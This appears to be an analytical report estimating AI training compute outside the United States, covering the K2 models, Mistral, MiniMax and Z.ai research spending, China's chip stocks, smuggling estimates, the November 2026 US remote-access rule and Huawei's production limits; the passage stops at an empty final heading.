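The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi develops the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and SK Telecom's A.X K2. The institute is based in the UAE, so the models count as Emirati under the headquarters rule wherever the chips are. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, and 12.25 trillion tokens of pre-training, or about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 50% more than DeepSeek-V3.

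Its successor is a family of six models. The flagship has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the institute pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 1.9 trillion from longer and more specialised texts, which comes to only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A less prominent model in the family took nearly twice as much compute, 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because all 32 billion of its parameters are active and the institute trained it on almost 24 trillion tokens.

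The six runs together took about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An estimate based on the flagship alone would miss nearly three-quarters of this compute. The institute chose to train models for devices ranging from phones to servers, though it could have trained one much larger model instead. It trained four of the models on the same text so that researchers can study how size and design affect learning. It also released the training data, the code and hundreds of intermediate versions of the models.

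The figure for Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is much smaller, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP without Meta's share.

### Hosting chips and controlling training

A data centre adds to a country's own training capacity only if local developers can decide what runs on it. The clearest example is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Mistral's 4,000 chips need about 10 megawatts, according to Journal du Net, so a gigawatt would power about 400,000 of them. In principle, that many chips could repeat Large 4's two months of training in about 14 hours. But any model OpenAI trained at the site would be American, and the Emirati university's training runs would be no larger.

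A country that hosts a foreign operator's data centre can tax it, regulate it and perhaps negotiate a share of the chips for its own developers. It can also rent out those chips, as Malaysian data centres do to Chinese companies. But the foreign operator decides which models to train, and the US government can attach conditions to the export of the chips.

Mistral is unusual in this group because it trained Large 4 in its own data centres. The company argues that companies and countries should choose where their models run and control the compute they need to expand their use of AI. It plans to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, a hundred times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4.

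That plan is not a forecast of Mistral's training compute, because the company will divide the capacity between research and customers. It has also started to offer other developers' open models on its infrastructure. Mistral could still move chips from customers to a training run, whereas a government that hosts someone else's data centre normally can't.

### Whether training compute has grown

Public evidence isn't good enough to fit a growth rate for any of these countries. For four developers, however, the largest runs of two generations can be compared, and in each case the later run appears to be smaller.

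| Developer | Earlier run (FLOP) | Later run (FLOP) | Later run as a share of the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 2, July 2024: 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Large 4, Oct 2026: about 1.0 × 10²⁵ | about half |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1: 2.0 × 10²⁴ | A.X K2: 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 82% |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | K2-V2, Dec 2025: 5.1 × 10²⁴ | K2-Horizon 32B, 2026: 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 90% |
| LLM-jp | LLM-jp-3 172B, Dec 2024: 2.2 × 10²⁴ | LLM-jp-4 8B, 2026: 5.4 × 10²³ | 25% |

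The decline at Mistral may not be real, because both estimates are uncertain and Large 2's is probably too high. The other three rows use the developers' own parameter and token counts. LLM-jp had by far the largest decline, because the consortium had earlier trained a model with 172 billion parameters on only about 2.1 trillion tokens. It has since used many fewer parameters and much more text, which makes a model cheaper to run.

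Although Mistral's training runs haven't grown, the combined peak speed of its training chips rose about 2.9-fold in the ten months between Large 3 and Large 4, and its planned cluster near Paris would be over three times as fast as the chips used for Large 4. Its training compute could soon grow faster than that of the Chinese start-ups. The other three developers have so far shown little sign of growth close to the two- to fourfold annual rate estimated for China.

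### Money and purpose

According to one argument, developers outside the United States and China can't keep scaling because staying at the frontier would take more money than any investor is likely to give them. Mistral's finances allow a rough test. If the $830 million loan covered the whole purchase, each GB300 cost about $60,000. At that price, the €3 billion from September would buy somewhat more than 50,000 chips if Mistral spent it on nothing else. At Large 4's rate of compute per chip, 50,000 chips would need about seven months to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

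So the largest known run is not absurdly out of reach for Europe's best-funded developer. But if frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since then, they are now about ten times as large, and the same chips would need six years to complete one. Lample puts the largest competitors' stocks at several hundred thousand to a million chips. At $60,000 each, 300,000 chips would cost $18 billion and a million $60 billion. The argument seems right about the frontier, unless governments provide far more money, but it does not rule out matching the well-documented Chinese runs, which Mistral has probably done already.

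Supporters of national programmes usually reply that the programmes aren't trying to reach the frontier. Liu and colleagues want Japan to be able to build AI that meets its own linguistic and social needs, and SK Telecom wants to reduce Korea's reliance on foreign proprietary systems. Both aims are reasonable. The supply of Korean web text is nearly exhausted, which suggests that language coverage doesn't require a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

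Developers training at this scale find it harder to be independent. SK Telecom generated some of its training text with stronger open-source models from other developers, LLM-jp used a Chinese model to select web pages, and both used American chips. If foreign developers stopped releasing their best models, these programmes would lose some of the help that makes small runs worthwhile. SK Telecom's purpose doesn't fully explain the modest size of its run, because it left half of its candidate text unused for lack of compute and time.

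The reply applies even less to Mistral, because it sells Large 4 as an alternative to American and Chinese models for programming, finance and security. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the preview as the best model from outside the US and China, but at least five Chinese open models scored higher, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 is behind the leading models in areas such as programming, and Lample expects it to improve as the new money pays for more training capacity, Capital reports.

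## What company accounts and developers say about total compute

Final training runs account for only a small part of what AI developers spend on research compute, so two developers' models can be much closer in size than their research budgets are. Few developers publish their total spending on research compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

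### The MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two companies' disclosed spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. It also compares the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 |
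| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Implied spending on final runs | $480 million | $27 million | $32 million |
| OpenAI's research compute spending as a multiple | – | 23 times | 35 times |
| OpenAI's spending on final runs as a multiple | – | 18 times | 15 times |

Developers pay for a model's training some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later. For Z.ai, those were the models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

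They took most of the training compute figures from Epoch AI's database and converted them into money:

cost ≈ training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The cost estimates assume that the companies used H800 chips, at 15–35% utilization in pre-training and a price of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. Training Z.ai's GLM-4.5, for example, took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 23% utilization and $2.12 an hour, roughly the middle of each range, that would take 5.4 million chip-hours and cost about $11 million. Across the full ranges, the cost would be between $5 million and $25 million.

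To see how much this uncertainty matters, Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating their calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run used one utilization rate and one price for all the models, because they reasoned that both depend mostly on market conditions at the time. This keeps the range of results wide, because an error in either number affects every model in the same direction and doesn't average out.

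The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The study assumes 5–20% utilization for it in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make the same training cost about three times as much.

One model makes up a large part of each company's total. GLM-4.5 accounts for about two-fifths of Z.ai's. At MiniMax it is Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute is unknown. Denain and Wu estimate its cost at $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% is somewhat too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research.

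OpenAI's 9.6% depends on an accounting assumption. Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If the cost was spread over four years, the share would fall to about 7%. If it wasn't spread, the share would rise to 12%, the same as Z.ai's. Z.ai's figure covers only fees paid to outside compute providers, so any research on the company's own chips would lower its share.

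Shares of spending also differ from shares of operations. Chips used for experiments often sit idle between jobs or while researchers look for bugs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. If experiments ran at 15% utilization and final runs at 25%, the 12.3% of spending that Z.ai put into final runs would account for about 19% of its operations, still a minority.

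### What final runs leave out

If outsiders could add up every final training run, they would put OpenAI 15 to 18 times ahead of Z.ai and MiniMax. But OpenAI's lead in research compute spending was 23 to 35 times. Totals for final runs therefore understate its lead by a factor of 1.3 over Z.ai and 2.4 over MiniMax.

Comparing single models is a worse guide to the gap between developers. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, is 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 falls in the middle of it. The two runs were probably of similar size, but OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that year, took nearly 9 times as much training compute as GLM-4.5, which is still less than the 23-fold gap in spending. GPT-4.5 took 48 times as much, which exceeds that gap because OpenAI put an unusually large part of its budget into that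 run. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, duration and price gives a cost of about $390 million, or four-fifths of OpenAI's spending on final training runs.

A developer's final training runs can shrink while its research compute grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts OpenAI's research compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

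The accounts also provide a check on some of the compute estimates. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same mid-range utilization and price, that run would have cost about $94 million, over three times what Z.ai spent on final runs in the following year. Even the most favourable assumptions give a cost of $43 million, so the estimate is probably several times too high.

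None of this measures the gap between China and the United States as a whole. MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups, and their budgets would have been enough to rent only about 7,600 and 11,600 H800s, respectively, around the clock. Alibaba and ByteDance can presumably afford far more, but there is no comparable breakdown of their spending.

### Spending in 2026

Both start-ups have published newer accounts, but these give total research and development expenses, including salaries. MiniMax (2026) reports $296.9 million for the first half of the year, 2.4 times the figure a year earlier, and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, a Turkish business report on Z.ai's results, gives 2.13 billion yuan (about $317 million), up 33.6%.

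OpenAI's spending has grown faster than MiniMax's or Z.ai's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If it does so again, it will spend about $25 billion on research compute. That is about 42 times MiniMax's annualized first-half expenses and 39 times Z.ai's, even if all of those expenses went to compute. The two start-ups may spend more in the second half, but they would have to spend much more to return to the earlier ratios of 35 and 23.

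### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company behind the frontier may not need to match the leader's research compute. OpenAI has to test many ideas to find the few that work at scale. A follower can learn some of the results from publications, rumours and the behaviour of the leader's models, or train on those models' outputs. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months.

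If followers do save on experiments this way, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's 22.6% is consistent with this explanation, as is Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train on, but Z.ai's 12.3% is hardly distinguishable from OpenAI's share.

Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Denain and Wu don't claim otherwise. MiniMax's high share depends on a guess about one video model. Even a reliable figure would be ambiguous, because a company would spend a large share on final runs whether it was copying successfully or couldn't afford the experiments it needed.

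In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leading developers can copy too, particularly from open-weight models. Both start-ups still spend several times as much on other research as on final training runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't removed the need for experiments.

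*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes innovations that take many operations to develop, for instance because researchers have to train large models, from those that take few operations but need a lot of hardware at once. A small developer could spread work on the first kind over a longer period, but would have to rent a large cluster for the second, even if only briefly.

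### Capital spending

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment, and listed companies report it regularly. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that China's leading internet companies had about $57 billion of capital spending in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their US peers, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. This is a loose comparison. It implies that the US companies spent about $570 billion, and Microsoft spent about $80 billion that year, so UBS must have counted a fairly large group or rounded heavily.

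Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, gave a US House committee newer spending figures. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone, about 36 times Alibaba's yearly figure, though their total includes all capital spending and Alibaba's covers only AI. ByteDance, which may have carried out China's largest training run, is privately held and doesn't have to publish such figures.

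Capital spending is a poor measure of training compute, mainly because it shows who buys chips rather than who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and MiniMax rents all of its research compute. Judged by capital spending, all three would seem to do hardly any training. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad appear in the data centre owners' accounts, so capital spending makes China's disadvantage look larger than it is.

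Comparing spending can also understate the gap in compute between American and Chinese companies. Chinese chipmakers can't buy the most advanced production machines, and Chan notes that the workaround raises the cost of each chip. A Chinese company that buys domestic chips therefore probably gets less compute for its money than an American one.

Even if a company uses all its own chips, its capital spending includes buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and chips that serve customers. The UBS ratio makes it very unlikely that Chinese companies could match American ones in total compute, but the difference in research compute could be considerably smaller or larger than the tenfold difference in capital spending.

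### What Lin and Tang said in January 2026

Two Chinese developers spoke about the gap at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has an abridged translation. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20%, and called that very optimistic.

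Lin said American compute "may overall exceed ours by one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. It isn't clear whether "ours" meant China's or Alibaba's. The 23-fold and 35-fold gaps in research spending fall within this range, but so would almost any serious estimate. Lin also had no special access to American companies' figures.

He knew much more about Alibaba's own chips. He said serving customers already took up the vast majority of the company's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount into next-generation research. If so, the gap in research compute would be larger than the gap in total compute. For example, if an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company uses a fifth, the American company has 25 times as much research compute.

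The start-ups' accounts look different. MiniMax's cost of sales, which should include the compute it uses to serve customers, was about $96 million in the first half of 2026, less than a third of its research and development (R&D) expenses. Z.ai's cost of sales was a third of its R&D expenses. Lin's description therefore seems to fit a large cloud company with many customers, but not every Chinese developer. The start-ups may be moving the same way, though. MiniMax's cost of sales grew 3.6-fold in a year, and Z.ai acknowledged in August that compute shortages at busy times were affecting its service.

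Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told the summit that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". He was talking about models, although the remark is sometimes quoted as evidence about compute. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), his reason was that American companies have many models they haven't released, so published test results may not show their full lead. That is plausible, but Tang couldn't have tested the unreleased models himself.

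Tang and Lin both had reasons to emphasise the difficulties. Z.ai co-hosted the event, and Tang suggested the government could help by reducing delivery burdens so that researchers could concentrate on breakthroughs, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). The moderator ended with an appeal for more compute for young researchers. A warning about scarcity supports such requests and could also help Lin's team compete for chips within Alibaba.

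But they also had reasons to sound confident. Z.ai had just listed its shares, and Alibaba sells access to its models. Saying that China will probably not lead the industry is bad publicity for both companies, so the general admission of a large gap is fairly credible. Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI for Tencent, was more hopeful than Lin about a Chinese company taking the lead, but he also named chip production as a main bottleneck.

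## Chip supply as a check on future training runs

Chinese companies had access to AI chips with the computing power of about 2.8 million H100s around the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. More than a third of that computing power came from chips rented abroad, and a US rule has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026. How fast Chinese training runs can grow now depends largely on how many chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make and how many of those chips one developer can use for a single model.

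### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk counted chips using sales data, company reports and known smuggling cases. It converted each type into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
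| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction, so it is probably less uncertain than the range suggests, provided the method is sound. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

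Legally imported chips add less to China's training capacity than their share of its computing power implies. Nearly half of the imported computing power comes from about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed for China. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, so it is good for running finished models but poor for training new ones. China also bought about 116,000 H800s, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3.

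Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times. The chips reached China legally or through smugglers, so an accurate count of imports would already include them, and the stockpiles add no compute beyond that count.

The same article cites a breakdown from the Institute for Progress in which remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a fifth. It gives no error range for these shares, but they are compatible with ChinaTalk's figures. If remote access were at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range and everything else stayed the same, it would make up 25% of the total and smuggled chips 19%. The two breakdowns may therefore differ only in their estimates of how much Chinese companies rent.

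There are two rough checks on ChinaTalk's total. One of its writers independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

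### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling start from known cases and then allow for undetected ones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used this kind of model for 2024 and got a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk ran a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. That median was 30% higher than its earlier figure of 240,000 because of news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

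Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a firmer lower bound because indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases equal about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Smuggled chips could therefore make up from a fifth to more than half of the stock inside China.

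Customs records provide some separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such mismatches can also have innocent causes, because importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries where they were sent. A Malaysian server sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China.

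Even if smuggling accounts for the whole $3.2 billion difference, it would explain only a small part of Epoch AI's median. At the H100's original price of about $44,000, that money would buy 73,000 chips. Newer chips give more compute for the same money, but some of the $3.2 billion would have gone to other expensive server parts. Either Malaysia was one of several routes or most of the chips that passed through it do not appear in these records.

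C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of chip diversion in trade records. It considers its count almost certainly too low because it examined only six months of government records and included only chips that the documents named.

Smuggled chips may be less useful than legally bought ones, because Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them if it failed. But industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that some Chinese companies have built large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They said this was far from enough for China's training needs. Smuggling may also become harder, since Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had introduced technology to track its chips' locations.

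### Chips rented abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the 2023 controls on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but Chinese companies could still rent chips. For example, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was remotely using around 2,300 advanced chips by November 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

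Nobody publishes a total for Chinese companies' rentals of cloud compute. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would say. It therefore estimated the size of known projects, such as a ByteDance-Oracle cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of US cloud compute could add more than 60% to China's own. ChinaTalk's median estimate implies an addition of 56%. The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence, because King calculates what is possible rather than measuring actual rentals.

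Chinese developers can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the time signals take to travel between China and the data centre, but the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same building, and engineers in Beijing only need to send data and instructions. Delays would matter if a developer spread one run over distant sites. The Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times reports that many Chinese labs have trained models in Malaysia and Indonesia.

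### Comparing national stocks

ChinaTalk uses an Epoch AI estimate that leading chip designers have supplied compute equal to 20 million H100s. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. On that estimate, their share would be about 14 million H100-equivalents, eight times the stock inside China. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent as Chinese lowers the ratio to five, although some of those chips would then be in both the American and Chinese totals.

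The gap in chip stocks is very likely growing. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total stock of AI chips a few months earlier.

In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that 2026 production will be 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so American production comes to about 17 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to between 160,000 and 400,000. If the five American companies get 71% of the new American chips, their stock will grow from eight times the stock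 inside China to between 10 and 13 times by the end of 2026. The lower figure assumes that smugglers bring as many chips into China in 2026 as ChinaTalk estimates they did in 2025.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to anyone who re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country. The rule also covers compute provided to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

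The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be at least three times the limit if each is at least as fast as an H100.

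A developer can do useful experiments with 760 H100s but not train a leading model. At 35% utilization, repeating DeepSeek-V3's pre-training on those chips would take nearly five months, and repeating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take about 14. Splitting the job between sites doesn't help, because BIS adds up the compute of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads. A training run across several sites would need such a network.

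The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers renting through an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it extends to customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. If a data centre won't disclose who owns its customers, the supplier has reason to suspect a prohibited use. The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos.

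Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the parties report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case. The deadline for some of these operators is 17 February 2027, according to BIS guidance issued on 1 December and reported by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Voice of America). Under the rule, operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is that they will be unable to buy more American chips.

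BIS's legal power to do this is in some doubt. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it assumed it needed a change in the law. A successful court challenge could reopen the rental market, but few data centre owners that depend on Nvidia are likely to risk their supply while they wait for a ruling.

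### Early effects

The best-sourced reports of these effects come from executives speaking to investors. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both run listed companies that would face consequences for misleading investors, though US restrictions are also a convenient explanation for a late model.

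The evidence for the start-ups is weaker. Lin cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was behind schedule. One unnamed source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can hardly explain the whole delay, because it took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have finished most of its training, and existing data centres still had three months to get a licence.

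Another possible cause is that American developers have become better at blocking distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorized distillation that it attributed to several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation affects post-training, and therefore intermediate releases, sooner than limits on remote access do. He expects those limits to mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

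The prediction about Moonshot also comes from a single unnamed source, who said the time between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if Moonshot lost all access to overseas compute. That is a worst case, but Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, considers Moonshot and Alibaba more dependent than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips abroad. Alibaba has a large business to fall back on, while Moonshot has to keep releasing models to attract investors.

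ByteDance may also lose some of its planned capacity. One person cited in the Wall Street Journal article said banks are reconsidering loans for Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, planned to use to serve ByteDance.

Some signs of scarcity predate the rule. Moonshot apologized in October, a month before the rule existed, for limiting use of its models. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because they lacked compute.

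SemiAnalysis's research director, Daniel Nishball, expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese labs. Others expect workarounds. Middlemen might lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, or Chinese companies might rent them in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the Journal that such arrangements would be risky and that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find.

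### China's block on the H200

The Chinese government has kept out chips that the United States is willing to sell. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200. It requires that sales not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers, that the buyer have adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. The Economist article reports that China then in effect blocked imports so that its companies would buy domestic chips.

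This deprives Chinese developers of a good deal of compute in the short term. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so 100,000 of them would increase the total compute that China has legally imported by more than a fifth. But Huawei and its competitors need large orders to pay for new factories, and developers have little reason to rewrite their software for domestic chips as long as they can get better ones. The Chinese government has apparently decided to accept a few years of slower training in exchange for a supply of chips that the United States cannot cut off.

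The block could be temporary. Dealers are said to hold many H200s in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let some of them into the mainland if the shortage gets worse. That would make the H200 a useful reserve against the November rule, because Beijing wouldn't have to wait years for new factories.

### Huawei, SMIC and CXMT

Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so that output would equal roughly 94,000 to 150,000 Nvidia chips, which is within the Institute for Progress's range. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

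Huawei plans two new chips for 2027 and others for 2028 and 2029. According to specifications published by Huawei and Nvidia, these will still be slower than Nvidia's best chips, and Feith expects the gap per chip could reach 17-fold in 2027. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting very large numbers of chips. It has installed many in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia, in one of China's largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that this data centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

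Some of Huawei's past output relied on dies made outside China. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 2 million Ascend 910B processor dies that reached Huawei through shell companies. TSMC says it has followed the export controls and has stopped these shipments. The 910C combines two such dies, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million dies, nearly all of which TSMC could in principle have supplied. ChinaTalk's figure for domestic chips is therefore poor evidence of how many China can make in future.

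Huawei now depends on SMIC, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker that can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's reported yield, the share of chips that work, was below 50% in mid-2025, compared with 90% at TSMC for the same generation of technology. SMIC therefore has to process almost twice as much silicon as TSMC for each working chip, and its capacity is growing slowly.

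Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips placed close to the processor. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also names memory and lithography as the hardest bottlenecks.

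UBS is more optimistic. It expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But market share is a misleading measure of chip supply, because if China keeps blocking imports and the United States keeps restricting chip exports to it, domestic chips will approach 100% of the market even if few are made.

### Training on domestic chips

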